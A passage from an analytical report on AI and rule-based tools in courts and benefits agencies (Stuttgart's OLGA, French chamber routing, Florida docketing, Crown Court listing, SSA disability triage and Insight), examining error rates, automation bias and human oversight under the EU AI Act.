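The court began the project with the ministry and IBM in 2022, and going from idea to working tool took about six months. Judges from the diesel panels helped design it. They listed the facts, or parameters, that OLGA should look for and defined the case groups based on their earlier rulings. One group might cover cars with a certain engine and emissions standard that were never recalled.

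For each appeal, OLGA analyses the lower court's judgment, the grounds of appeal and the other side's response. It identifies each document's sections, which helps it estimate how reliable a value is. For example, a mileage figure in the section on undisputed facts is especially reliable because both parties accept it.

OLGA then uses the values to suggest a case group. According to the IBM slide presentation *KI-basierte Massenverarbeitung in der Justiz* (Metz, 2024), judges can check and correct the suggestion. They can also open the passage each value came from, as the law students in the Los Angeles experiment could, to confirm an engine type, for example, without reading 180 pages.

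In quite a few cases, OLGA finds several values for the same parameter, or values that contradict each other. It then can't assign the appeal to one group, so the judge decides what to do. Contradictions are a sensible reason to involve a person, since a lawyer who reuses a form may leave in a paragraph about another client's car. But if the wrong engine type appears and nothing contradicts it, the appeal may go into the wrong group without warning.

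Once OLGA has grouped the appeals, judges can filter them, and a presiding judge can fill a hearing day with cases that involve the same engine, emissions standard and law firm. German law allows a panel to skip the hearing for an appeal with no prospect of success if all its judges agree. In these cases, OLGA inserts details such as the purchase price and mileage into a template that the panel has approved.

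The panel must tell the parties beforehand that it intends to dismiss the appeal, and why. The buyer can then point out a factual error before the decision, a chance that applicants in Strasbourg did not have when staff chose their track. But the buyer's lawyer has to read the notice carefully, and a firm with thousands of these cases may be as rushed as the court.

Working in batches also makes it easier to overlook an unusual case. *Grundlagenpapier 2026* (2026), by the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts, warns that automation bias becomes more likely when people routinely make many similar decisions. It also describes a "default effect", in which people tend to keep whatever is already in front of them, even if they distrust the system that produced it. A prepared dismissal is such a default, so requiring all the judges on a panel to agree helps only if at least one of them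 checks the case file.

### A new legal test

OLGA's case groups depended on the law staying the same, but it changed in 2023. Until then, buyers who sued a manufacturer generally had to show that it had harmed them intentionally. On 21 March 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in a case against Mercedes-Benz, that EU rules on vehicle approval also protect individual buyers. On 26 June Germany's Federal Court of Justice therefore ruled that buyers could receive compensation without proving intent. They would keep the car and receive between 5% and 15% of the purchase price, an amount the court called differential damage.

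The court had to limit its use of OLGA even before these rulings. An adviser to the EU court had raised doubts about the German approach, and the Stuttgart panels could hardly treat an appeal as hopeless while the question was open. Spoenle calls this a partial setback for the dismissal templates. Judges could still use the tool to schedule similar cases together.

The new test also required facts that the old one had not. Buyers can lose some or all of their compensation if they have used the car heavily and it is still worth a lot. To calculate this, the court needs the current mileage, the chassis number and the date of first registration, which were often missing from the files. The four panels agreed on a standard order asking the parties for them. The project team worked on linking OLGA to a commercial database of used-car values and on having it calculate damages with formulas set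 by the judges.

An invented example shows how much can depend on one number. A buyer paid €30,000 for a new car with an expected life of 250,000 km, and the court sets the differential damage at 10%, or €3,000. The car was therefore worth only €27,000 when it was bought. The value of the buyer's use and the car's resale value reduce the compensation only by the amount their total exceeds €27,000. If they total €30,000, the buyer receives nothing.

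| | Actual mileage: 105,000 km | Misread mileage: 150,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Value of use so far | €12,600 | €18,000 |
| Resale value | €14,000 | €12,500 |
| Total | €26,600 | €30,500 |
| Compensation left | €3,000 | €0 |

Two swapped digits in the mileage would cost this buyer the whole €3,000. A judge who read only the draft might miss the mistake, because the draft would use the wrong mileage throughout and its sums would add up. The judge would see the mistake at once on opening the source passage.

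If OLGA fails to mark a case in which the buyer has no damage left, the case goes to a hearing and the court loses some time. But wrongly marking a case as having no damage left can lead to an unjustified dismissal. If the court can check only some of the results thoroughly, it should start with those marked for dismissal.

### A trial with at most 400 appeals

The panels tested the new procedure in 2024. They picked their oldest appeals in which the available data suggested that no damage was left, and sent the parties the order asking for more information. Each panel limited itself to 100 cases to avoid overloading court staff and lawyers, so the trial covered at most 400. If the answers showed that a buyer might still be owed money, the panel planned to set a hearing date promptly. Otherwise, it would use OLGA to prepare a decision from the agreed template.

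Starting small was also a good idea because a mistake in a formula would have affected only a few hundred appeals, and the judges could have corrected it before using the formula on thousands.

Spoenle reports that the trial was successful and that the panels gradually extended the procedure to all pending appeals. Spoenle doesn't say how many values the judges corrected or how many of the selected cases really had no damage left. If the judges had fully checked 400 results and found no errors, the error rate for similar cases would probably have been below 0.75%, by the rule of three. That would be a strong result, but only for appeals that already looked like candidates for dismissal, not for those that OLGA had not selected.

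### Why the backlog shrank

The Stuttgart court's backlog of diesel appeals fell from 13,000 in 2023 to fewer than 5,000 by autumn 2025. That is a drop of more than 60% in roughly two years, even though new appeals kept coming in. More than 28,000 had been filed over the years, but the court never had that many pending at once. Several things that happened between 2023 and 2025 may have contributed to the drop.

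The time OLGA saves on searching probably explains only a small part of any reduction in the backlog. Saving half an hour on each of 13,000 appeals would free 6,500 hours, or about 3.6 years of work for one judge at 1,800 hours a year. If the four panels had three judges each, they had about 24 judge-years over two years, so the saving would be about 15%. Avoiding hearings, or holding many similar ones on the same day, could save far more. The judges told the ministry in 2023 that without OLGA it would take many years to clear the backlog with the existing staff.

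The panels could dismiss appeals in bulk only because the Federal Court of Justice had settled the main legal question. The ruling also gave both sides a good idea of what a case was worth, which makes it easier to settle or withdraw. OLGA can estimate the damage for a letter that invites the parties to settle before a hearing, but lawyers could have worked out from the 5% to 15% range, without software, whether a case was worth continuing.

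Filings also fell. Spoenle describes a slight increase after the 2023 rulings, then a rapid change in 2025 as the wave of diesel cases ended. The OLG Bamberg's *Gleichbleibend hohes Arbeitsaufkommen* (2026) suggests that this was not specific to Stuttgart. The Bamberg court, which is not part of the OLGA project, received 1,115 new civil appeals in 2025, after diesel cases had driven very sharp increases in earlier years. Its president described the overall workload as high but at its usual level. Fewer new appeals would have let the Stuttgart panels spend more time on old ones, with or without OLGA.

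The most plausible explanation is that these causes reinforced each other. The 2023 ruling reduced much of the dispute to prices, dates and mileages, which software can extract, and OLGA helped the panels apply the ruling to thousands of files. Researchers could better estimate how much each contributed by comparing how many diesel appeals courts closed per judge before and after they introduced OLGA, and over the same period in courts that never had it. The higher regional court in Karlsruhe, in the same state, was also using OLGA by April 2025, whereas the ministry's 2023 answer describes its use only in Stuttgart.

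The law has also kept developing in ways that are harder to turn into parameters. In December 2025, the OLG Nürnberg held that a software update can cancel out the differential damage entirely, provided it significantly reduces the risk of restrictions on using the car and does not itself contain an illegal device (*Kein Differenzschaden für Diesel-Fahrzeug nach Bereitstellung eines Software-Updates*, 2025). OLGA could probably find out from the file whether a car received an update, but a judge has to assess whether the update meets those conditions, which is a technical and legal question.

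### What the ministry told parliament

Opposition members of the state parliament asked the ministry in October 2023 how it judged OLGA's success. The ministry replied that OLGA was a success because judges found it noticeably helpful and believed it greatly reduced the time they spent establishing what was in dispute. The answer, as recorded by the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, includes no error rate, measured time saving or count of how often judges changed a suggested case group.

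The ministry also quoted talks and articles by the judge in charge of the project. One of the quoted sentences, about planning more effective hearing days, appears in almost the same words in Spoenle's law journal article, so the two accounts are not independent.

Karrais and Weinmann (2025) asked for an update in April 2025 in *Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Justiz Baden-Württemberg*. The ministry answered that specialised tools such as OLGA give more accurate and predictable results than general-purpose systems, and that their mistakes are easier to trace. It said regular user feedback helped improve the tools. These claims are plausible, but the ministry gave no figures to support them. It also said it was not pursuing systems that propose decisions.

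The judges' opinions are still useful evidence, because the judges use OLGA on real files and would probably notice if it kept getting engine types wrong. They are less likely to notice an occasional wrong value that looks reasonable, especially if they open the source passage only when something seems odd. Their feedback can show that the tool is convenient and free of glaring faults, but not how many errors reach decisions.

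*Grundlagenpapier 2026* recommends that after a pilot, courts not only collect user feedback but also check whether the tool met its quality goals and whether there were any incidents, ideally with researchers involved. They should also test the model again later, and adjust it or switch it off if its performance gets worse. The Stuttgart court, which uses OLGA, would be a natural place to start because its president co-led the working group behind the paper. Judges there could extract the parameters from a few hundred random appeals without seeing OLGA's values, and the court could report how often judges change the suggested group.

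### FRAUKE and MAKI

German local courts near large airports have a similar problem with claims for delayed and cancelled flights. Under EU rules, compensation depends mainly on the flight distance and the length of the delay, and an airline does not have to pay if extraordinary circumstances, such as a severe storm, caused the disruption. As with the diesel cases, the filings look much alike, and a few facts settle many of the claims.

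FRAUKE helps judges at the local court in Frankfurt write judgments. Metz explains that it extracts details from the filings and suggests standard passages that fit the outcome. If the judge has already chosen that outcome, as Madeira Dezem does in São Paulo before asking for a draft, FRAUKE can affect the reasons given but has less influence on who wins. The judgment could still contain a wrong flight time, and a standard passage could leave out an argument specific to the passenger.

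IBM and the court developed FRAUKE as a demonstrator in 2022, and the project has since ended. Lower Saxony leads MAKI, a project meant to help with mass claims more generally by structuring and summarising files and comparing the parties' arguments. Several other states have joined, including Hesse, where Frankfurt is, and Baden-Württemberg, which had said in 2025 that it would watch the project before deciding whether to use it.

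| | OLGA | FRAUKE | MAKI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Diesel appeals | Air-passenger claims | Mass claims, including air-passenger claims |
| What the software does | Extracts facts, suggests a case group, fills in templates | Extracts facts, suggests passages for a judgment | Structures, summarises and compares material in the files |
| Main thing to check | Wrong values and wrong groups | Wrong values and unsuitable passages | Omissions and misstated arguments |
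| Status in April 2026 | In regular use | Finished demonstrator | In testing and development |

The project overview in *Grundlagenpapier 2026* gives each tool's status and purpose but no test results, and Metz's slides give no accuracy figures for FRAUKE. The two tools therefore show what German courts want from this software, but not how well it works. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*, the federal government said that software for removing names from judgments had achieved higher hit rates than people working by hand, but finding a name in a text is much easier than summarising a dispute without leaving out an important argument.

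Air-passenger tools should be fairly easy to test, at least for the basic facts. Airports and flight-tracking services record when planes land, so a court could compare the extracted delays with those records. Summaries would take more work to test, because someone would have to read the files to find out what the summaries left out.

Courts in North Rhine-Westphalia already use a very simple program, without AI, for the same kind of claim. It searches a filing for signs that it concerns passenger rights, then transfers the parties' names and addresses to the court's case system so that staff don't have to type them in. The local court in Erding, near Munich airport, is piloting more ambitious software, intended to draft judgments for certain flight cases from data in the claim. The claim gives only the passenger's side, so a judge would have to check especially carefully what the airline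 said about a storm or a closed runway.

### What the EU AI Act requires of courts

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. A tool can therefore be high-risk even if it only assists with a decision.

Tools are exempt from the high-risk class if they pose no significant risk to people's rights, for example because they don't materially influence the outcome. The exemption can cover narrow procedural tasks, such as turning free text into structured data, and work that only prepares for a human assessment. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments, are also outside the high-risk class. Whoever is responsible for the tool must be able to show that the exemption applies.

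The Act requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act specifically says that they must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority, and support them. In an approved court project, this organisation would normally be the state or its justice administration rather than the individual judge, who remains responsible for the decision.

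The Act does not set a minimum time for checking a case or require random audits of cases that a tool left out. A court could give its judges a correction button and training and still leave them too little time to use either properly. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to state the system's accuracy in the instructions, which might do more to reveal errors. If this applied to OLGA, the court would have to receive an accuracy figure, which the ministry's answers to parliament do not include, although the public might not see it.

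These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. According to the National Law Review, it took effect three days later and moved the date for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The original Act gave public authorities longer, until 2 August 2030, to make high-risk systems already in use comply, and by then the Stuttgart court may have no diesel appeals left to sort.

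### Which side of the line is OLGA on?

German legal writers disagree about how to classify tools that extract facts from court files to group cases. Some see this as preparation, while others point out that helping a court establish the facts is what the high-risk list describes. The federal government seems to take a broad view. According to heise online, the justice ministry holds that the Act consistently treats decision-support systems in court proceedings as high-risk.

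Some of OLGA's functions fit the exemption better than others. Finding an engine type and linking to the page is a good example of turning text into structured data. Grouping appeals is a less clear fit, because the groups follow the panels' case law and can suggest how an appeal will end. Brazil's rules would probably treat this grouping as low-risk if a person supervised it. Calculating that a buyer has no damage left, and marking the case for possible dismissal, comes very close to applying the law to the facts.

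Spoenle compares OLGA to a legal assistant and says it cannot interfere in the decision, because the judges set the criteria, can verify every value and always make the decision themselves. This is a good argument that the judges control the legal standard. It is less convincing on whether OLGA influences the outcome, since the invented buyer in the mileage example would lose €3,000 under a formula that the judges had chosen and approved.

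OLGA uses machine learning to find the numbers for its damage calculation in the file, so the result is only as reliable as that step. A judge could do the same arithmetic in a spreadsheet without falling under the AI Act, but a person would have read those numbers in the file. Spoenle describes OLGA after the 2023 rulings as calculating damages automatically and selecting cases for dismissal, and that version therefore looks like a high-risk system. A version that only extracted facts and showed where they came from would have a much better claim to the exemption.

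The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, whatever the software is used for. A program with a few hundred handwritten rules could therefore sort the same appeals into the same groups and mark the same ones for dismissal, and the court would have none of the Act's oversight duties. Its rules would be easier to inspect, as PretorIA's are, but a judge in a hurry could just as easily accept a wrong mileage from it.

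## France, Florida and England: routing filings and scheduling cases

Stuttgart's OLGA groups appeals by facts that can decide them. Other courts give software the narrower job of routing or scheduling filings and cases. France's Cour de cassation uses it to pick a chamber for each civil appeal, and some county clerks in Florida use it to enter filings in the court record. Judges in England and Wales plan to use it to find criminal cases that are ready for trial. None of these steps involves judging the merits, so an error usually causes delay, and the length of the delay depends largely on whether anyone notices the error.

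### Choosing a chamber in Paris

About 13,500 cases a year reach the Cour de cassation. Criminal appeals all go to one chamber. In other cases, the appellant's lawyer files a brief with the legal grounds of appeal, and the court assigns the case to one of five specialised chambers. According to the court's 2025 report on AI, lawyers and junior judges in its research service used to do this sorting by hand. They took turns at an unsorted pile, and whoever was on duty had to know nearly 200 subject codes and the sometimes complicated rules about which code took priority.

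In 2020 a data scientist and the service's judges built a model for this in two months, but fitting it into the court's case system took another year. The model predicts the chamber from the grounds of appeal, which are easy to locate because the briefs follow a standard structure. The developers didn't need to label the briefs themselves, since staff had been recording the right chamber for some 15 years. Vie publique's *La Cour de cassation à l'épreuve du numérique et de l'intelligence artificielle* (2021) puts the training set at about 100,000 briefs when the tool went into service.

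The model chose the right chamber for 87% of briefs from 2020, none of which were in its training data. By 2025 the court put the model's success rate at just over 90%. The older figure is easier to interpret because the newer one, like Victor's 90%, may count wrong suggestions that staff accepted as successes. The court calls the remaining errors marginal, but a 90% success rate would mean 1,000 errors in every 10,000 briefs.

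### Who confirms the chamber

Twelve lawyers in the research service check the suggestions, working in offices that each correspond to one chamber. They correct the suggested chamber where necessary and give each appeal one of more than 900 codes, which also determines its section within the chamber. Judges in the chambers then check this work and choose the procedure for each appeal.

The routing takes 25% to 40% of the twelve lawyers' time. If each works 1,600 hours a year, that is 4,800 to 7,680 hours, or at least 21 to 34 minutes per appeal, compared with about six minutes for a whole application in Strasbourg. The French lawyers also have to read the grounds of appeal to pick one code out of 900, whereas a clerk using Victor confirms a theme the software has already suggested.

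The new arrangement narrows what each lawyer sees, because each office now receives a list that the model has already sorted for its chamber. A specialist in employment law will spot a lease dispute in that list at once, but may well keep an appeal that could go to either of two chambers.

If the office misses an error, the chamber judge who receives the appeal has a good chance of catching it. The appeal then needs a new code and a new chamber, and is presumably delayed by some days or weeks. Each correction also gives the developers a new example, and they have regularly improved the model by comparing its output with the staff's analysis. The court could learn more by counting the appeals that change chambers after the first check, since both the model and the lawyers got these wrong.

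### What the court chose to leave to people

The court's working group scored possible uses of AI from 0 to 3 on 13 criteria, covering ethics, law, usefulness, technology and cost. A higher score is better on every criterion. The table gives some of the scores for three uses that involve sorting appeals.

| Criterion | Fully automatic routing | Flagging appeals of special interest | Finding appeals with the same parties or ruling |
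|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on fundamental rights | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gain in quality | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Gain in efficiency | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Available data | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Proven feasibility | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Demands on legal staff | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Fully automatic routing would mean little or no human checking. The group saw it as an opportunity, but there are too few labelled examples for so many codes, and staff would have to spend a lot of time producing more. The group gave the idea the top score on rights, meaning it would have no effect on them.

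That seems to conflict with the same report's insistence on human involvement at every stage of decision-making, starting with the analysis of the file. The two positions are compatible only if choosing a chamber is not part of making the decision. That view is reasonable as long as someone in the chamber can send the appeal elsewhere.

For flagging, by contrast, the chambers tell the research service which legal questions they want to hear about, and staff send them a monthly list of matching appeals. The group saw a major risk that software would do this worse, because the criteria for flagging are subtle and keep changing. Missed appeals are another reason for caution, which the scores do not reflect. An appeal that staff fail to flag still reaches the right chamber, but the chamber may decide it as a routine case without learning that it raised one of those questions. None of the 13 criteria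 deals specifically with how anyone would discover an error, although the one on rights covers whether a use needs monitoring.

People also still choose which of the court's three tracks each appeal takes. Vie publique describes a short track for appeals with an obvious answer, an in-depth one for the most complex, and an intermediate one. The working group has considered software that would detect signs of complexity, such as a new legal question or conflicting rulings. If judges came to rely on the software, a difficult appeal that it missed could end up on the short track, where the appeal would get less attention and the mistake might go unnoticed.

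### Filing without a clerk in Florida

In American courts, a clerk's office dockets each filing by entering it in the official record of the right case, where the judge and the parties can find it. Slides by eFileTexas (2024) for the Texas Judicial Council show how software can do this work. One program monitors the queue for new filings and locks them. Another downloads and classifies the document, and a third checks the filer's form entries against it. The software then accepts, returns or rejects the filing and updates the clerk's records.

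Whether a person sees a filing can depend on a confidence threshold. A classifier usually gives each label a score between 0 and 1. Filings that score above the office's cut-off go straight into the record, and the rest go to a clerk. Suppose an office receives 10,000 filings. With a cut-off of 0.80, the software might docket 8,000 alone and get 160 wrong. With a cut-off of 0.95, it might docket 4,200 and get 21 wrong, but clerks would have to handle 5,800 filings instead of 2,000.

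The score is only the model's own estimate. A score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of being right only if people have re-checked filings with that score and found the model right about 95% of the time. The Cour de cassation uses a related method when it removes names from rulings before publication. A second model picks out the rulings where the first may have made mistakes, and a person re-reads those.

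Palm Beach County has gone furthest with automation among the Florida offices with published figures. According to the National Center for State Courts' *Artificial Intelligence in State Courts* (2025), nine software robots there do the work of 45 full-time employees, and 42% of filings go through without human review. The center, a non-profit that advises American courts, gives neither the threshold nor an error rate for that 42%.

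The best evidence of accuracy comes from a 2018 pilot, in which the county's staff re-checked every document the software had processed. Brunette reports in *Humanizing Justice* that they found it 98% to 99% accurate. However, the pilot covered only a few document types, chosen because the risk was low. Brunette adds that the software was far more accurate than people, but doesn't say how often people were wrong.

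The National Center for State Courts' *Improving document processing with automation*, a case study from Texas, makes the same claim with the same gap. It describes software that was right about 60% of the time at first and almost 95% after learning from each office's data, which it calls "better than human performance". If 10,000 filings went through unchecked, 95% accuracy would leave 500 errors and 99% would leave 100, so the Palm Beach result can't be assumed to hold in other courts. Texas staff also spent less time reviewing the output as their confidence grew, so they would be slower to notice if it got worse.

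The Texas court now runs its software only during working hours, although it could run around the clock. When it did, staff arrived on Monday mornings to find two and a half days' worth of approved filings waiting for review, and they felt they were always behind. The court made the change to reduce stress, but it may also have improved the checking, since people facing a large pile are tempted to hurry.

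### What a docketing error looks like

Clerks make mistakes without software. In Leon County, Florida, the chief judge complained that filings often stayed out of the record for seven to ten days. According to the *Letter to Chief Justice Muniz re Clerk Marshall*, a lawyer might refer in a hearing to a document filed a week earlier that the judge could not open. In the clerk's reply, *Clerk Marshall letter to Chief Justice Muniz*, Marshall explained a wrong entry from April 2025. Two colleagues had approached a deputy clerk at once, one with a document and one with a question, just as a lawyer was telling the judge that the case was moving to drug court. The deputy made the wrong entry, and an order for the defendant's arrest followed.

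These errors came to light because people needed the record and found it incomplete or wrong. A judge who can't open a motion, for example, will ask where it is, and somebody will look for it. The errors weren't harmless, since the arrest order had gone out before anyone noticed the mistake.

Checking a sample of filings could catch such errors earlier. In an early test in Okaloosa, another Florida county, a clerk took about seven minutes to enter a filing and the software took about two, according to Court Technology Bulletin's *Clerk Bot* (2017). If re-checking a filing takes as long as entering it by hand, an office could re-check 300 unreviewed filings in 35 hours. If it found no errors, the rule of three would suggest an error rate below 1%. There is no known published check of this kind for the filings that Palm Beach now dockets without human review.

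The same office also uses AI to review applications for indigency, in which people say they are too poor to pay, according to the Palm Beach County Clerk's *Clerk's Office Recognized for Embracing AI* (2025). The office is less likely to hear about an error in these reviews, because an applicant it wrongly turns down may just give up, whereas a lawyer whose motion disappears will complain.

### Looking for trial-ready cases in the Crown Court

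The Crown Court, which hears the most serious criminal cases in England and Wales, has a backlog of 80,203 cases, according to the Ministry of Justice, compared with about 38,000 before the pandemic. Listing is the process of assigning each case a courtroom and a date. Its most visible failure is an "ineffective" trial, which cannot go ahead on the day, for example because a witness is missing or the evidence is not ready.

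The government announced two kinds of AI for the Crown Court in June 2026, and press reports have tended to treat them as one. The first is a set of assistants for legal research, document summaries and case management, which did not exist yet, according to New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026). The second is a listing tool that would identify trial-ready cases and group similar hearings. The UK government's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* promises to test the assistants in "highly controlled environments" before any court uses them. It says judges are already planning to use the listing tool. Scottish Legal News' *Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court* presents both as parts of a single pilot, but the promised safeguards may not cover the listing tool.

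The clearest safeguard for listing comes from Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice and head of the judiciary, who said that listing decisions "will remain a judicial function", the Law Gazette reported. Carr hopes software can flag trials at risk of being ineffective and, in the longer term, identify other cases that deserve priority. So (2026) reports in *UK's new judicial national listing framework to utilize artificial intelligence* that AI is also meant to support a new national listing framework, which was due before the summer through an updated practice direction.

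As of early December 2026, there are no known published results for the listing tool and no known public definition of "trial-ready" to test it against. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, has asked for a thorough evaluation of the pilot. The size of the backlog would be a poor measure of the tool's success, because the ministry is also trying to reduce it in other ways. It has lifted the financial limit on the Crown Court's work for the year, is putting case coordinators in every Crown Court and wants judges to hear some cases without a jury. It projects that the backlog will reach 113,000 cases by 2029 without court reform, even with record investment.

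### Errors that nobody sends back

If a tool that looks for trial-ready cases marks one as ready too soon, the trial collapses on the day in front of a judge, lawyers and perhaps a jury, and the court records it. A ready case that the tool passes over stays in the queue, where it looks like thousands of others. A French judge who receives a misrouted appeal can notice the error, but no one receives a case that was passed over. Files that PretorIA leaves without a useful label in Colombia can go unnoticed in the same way.

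This can distort the record. In a hypothetical court, 600 of 1,000 cases are ready for trial. The tool marks 500 as ready, and judges list them all.

| | Actually ready | Not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as ready | 450 trials go ahead | 50 trials collapse |
| Not marked | 150 wait needlessly | 350 wait with good reason |

The court would probably be pleased that 90% of the listed trials went ahead, but it would not see that the tool had missed 150 cases, three times the number of trials that collapsed, and that its recall was only 75%.

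Retraining could make this worse. In Paris, staff can correct an appeal sent to any of the five chambers, so the model can learn from every kind of mistake. If developers retrained a listing tool only on trials that judges had listed, the data would include the 50 failures but none of the 150 misses. The easiest way to reduce the failures would be to mark fewer cases as ready, which would raise the success rate but leave more people waiting.

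Letting judges decide does not solve this if they mainly look at the cases the tool puts forward. Someone also has to look at the others. Case coordinators could draw 50 unmarked cases at random each month and ask both sides whether they are ready to start. In the example, about 15 of the 50 would be ready, so even a small sample would reveal the problem. The court could also set a date by which a person reviews each case, whatever the software suggests, so that no case waits indefinitely because of one wrong label.

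Telling the parties how the tool had marked their case would help too, because they know best whether their witnesses and evidence are ready. A defendant in custody would have good reason to object to a wrong label, but one who is on bail and expects to be convicted may be happy to leave it uncorrected.

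## United States benefits hearings: software that sorts claims and checks draft decisions

It is hard to count the ready cases that an English listing tool passes over. The US Social Security Administration has faced the same difficulty since 2006, when it began using software to pull the clearest disability claims out of the queue. It also has a program called Insight that checks decisions written by people for possible errors, whereas in the courts described so far, people mostly check what software suggests.

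### From application to hearing

The agency pays benefits to people who cannot work because of a medical condition that will last at least a year or is likely to end in death. More than two million people apply each year, according to *An Operational Approach to Eliminating Backlogs in the Social Security Disability Program* (Ray and Sklar, 2019). Staff ask up to five questions about each applicant. The first three are whether the applicant still earns more than a set amount, whether the condition is severe, and whether it matches one of roughly 200 on an official list. If it matches, staff approve the claim. If not, they ask whether the applicant can still do their old job or any other work, and approve only those who can do neither.

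A state office decides each claim first, and an applicant it turns down can ask for a second look. The next step is a hearing before an administrative law judge, who considers the claim afresh and can take new evidence. These judges work inside the agency that pays the benefits. An applicant who loses there can go to the agency's Appeals Council and then to a federal court, but few cases get that far. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, counted about 1,500 judges in 162 hearing offices. They estimated that a successful claim is worth around $270,000 over a lifetime, plus health insurance. Between 2008 and 2019, most people who appealed waited more than a year, and nearly 110,000 died before getting a final decision.

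Their account of the agency's software is the fullest, but it is partly an insider's. Glaze created Insight, and Ray, another of the four authors, was a senior manager in the appeals office that developed it. *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), an audit by the agency's internal watchdog, the SSA Office of the Inspector General, helps balance their account. The table combines the audit's backlog figures with those in the Social Security Administration's *Caseload Analysis Report* (2026). Fiscal years run from October to September.

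| Date | Hearings pending | Average time to process a case |
|---|---|---|
| End of fiscal 2010 | 705,367 | 426 days |
| End of fiscal 2016 | 1,122,014 | 543 days |
| January 2019 | 779,069 | 532 days |
| Start of fiscal 2026 | 278,526 | 264 days (October) |
| End of July 2026 | 362,272 | 275 days (July) |

Software probably explains little of the backlog's long fall after 2016. Insight did not reach all hearing offices until September 2018, and the backlog had shrunk by about 30% by January 2019. Applications were also falling. State offices received 3.15 million cases in fiscal 2011 and 2.1 million in 2020, a drop of a third (Koudou and Dely 2022, *Quick Disability Determination Cases*).

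### Putting likely approvals first

Quick Disability Determinations is a model that scores each new application to identify people who will very probably qualify and whose medical evidence should be easy to get. The Social Security Administration tried it in the Boston region in August 2006 and has used it nationally since February 2008. According to the agency's AI inventory (2024), the scores are based on historical data from millions of application forms.

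The model flags a case to move it up the queue. Within one working day of receiving a flagged case, the state office assigns it to an adjudicator with experience of priority work. The adjudicator applies the same standards as in any other case and can deny the claim. This division of labour is sensible because the software determines when someone reads the file but has no formal role in the decision. However, the adjudicator knows that the model rated approval as very likely, so automation bias could still lead them to approve a borderline claim.

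Koudou and Dely report that the model flagged between 6.3% and 7.4% of cases a year from fiscal 2015 to 2020. The median flagged case took 13 or 14 days, compared with 83 to 100 days for the others. Some of that gap would exist without the model, because it selects cases with clear evidence, which are quicker to decide. The agency could better estimate the model's effect by comparing cases that scored just above the cut-off with those just below it. It has data for this because it raised its target from 3.8% of cases in 2009 to 6.5% in 2015, which moved cases to the front that would have waited under the old target.

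The flagged cases include gravely ill people. Among adults who applied in fiscal 2015 and eventually won benefits, 32.1% of those with flagged cases died within a year of applying, compared with 4.5% of the rest.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how many urgent cases the model leaves in the ordinary queue. State offices received about 125,000 flagged adult cases that year. Even if all of those applicants won, only about 40,000 would have died within a year. The offices also received about 2.08 million adult cases without a flag. If a third of those applicants eventually won and 4.5% of the winners died within a year, that would be about 31,000 deaths. The model may therefore have left unflagged nearly as many dying applicants as it flagged.

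The model did not necessarily err in all 31,000 cases. It flags applications likely to be approved, not applicants likely to die, and some of these people will have died of something that was not in their application. Others may have been on Compassionate Allowances, a separate fast track for the most severe conditions. Koudou and Dely treat the high death rate among flagged applicants as a sign that the process works, but that rate gives no information about the people it missed. Staff could randomly sample a few hundred unflagged cases in which the applicant won and soon died, and check whether the application form already contained enough to justify a flag.

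A false alarm does much less harm here. The adjudicator opens a case a few weeks early, finds that it isn't clear-cut and handles it normally.

### Similar appeals in one batch

Staff at the Appeals Council built a clustering tool that grouped similar cases into small batches, on the theory that someone who works on several similar cases in a row has to look up the relevant rules only once. The tool used data that staff had already recorded in an electronic form, such as the type of decision and the issues in dispute, so nobody had to read the files first.

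The same employees handled the cases as before, but in a different order. The agency had concluded that administrative procedure law did not allow specialised units for particular types of case. This limited the savings from clustering, but it also meant that no applicant came before a specialist with fixed views on one illness.

Glaze and colleagues write that the project appeared to reduce both processing time and the number of faulty cases that needed rework. The project ran only for a limited time, and they give no figures. The idea is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for the other two tools. An unusual case is easier to overlook, as with Stuttgart's batches of diesel appeals, so a trial would have to measure those errors as well as speed.

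The appeals office also built a model that estimated the probability of an award from basic case data. Staff generally worked on the cases with the highest probabilities first, but the agency did not show adjudicators the numbers, to avoid prejudicing them. Withholding the numbers removes most of the anchoring problem that clerks at Brazil's Supreme Court face when Victor shows them a theme. An adjudicator who knew about the ordering could still guess that a case near the top was a likely approval.

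Hiding the numbers mattered because the model predicted far too many awards. It rated 10% of cases as likely awards, while fully favourable decisions normally made up 2.5% to 3%. If 1,000 cases contained 30 awards and the model put all 30 among its 100 likely ones, the other 70 would still be false alarms. The ratings are quite useful for ordering a queue, because someone looking for awards has to read 100 files instead of 1,000. But most of the "likely award" ratings would have been wrong as advice on how to decide.

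### Insight: alerts about a written decision

For hearing decisions, the judge usually writes instructions, a decision writer turns them into a draft, and the judge reviews it. When a staff member clicks a button, the Insight software extracts the draft's findings, adds stored facts such as the claimant's date of birth, and checks for roughly 30 kinds of problem using handwritten rules and machine learning. For example, it can flag a decision that relies on a rule for the wrong age group. It then lists the possible errors with links to the relevant policies.

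Hearing offices use Insight on draft decisions, so mistakes can be fixed before a decision goes out. Analysts at the appeals office use it on decisions already issued, before they recommend whether to uphold them or send them back. Insight does not propose an outcome, and users see an on-screen reminder to treat an alert as a starting point.

It uses the decision and the agency's case data, but not the underlying medical records, which can run to hundreds of pages. It can therefore find a contradiction between two paragraphs, but it can't detect that a judge overlooked a doctor's report if the decision is consistent without it. PretorIA in Colombia has the same limitation, because it reads what judges wrote but not what claimants filed.

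### What the agency measured

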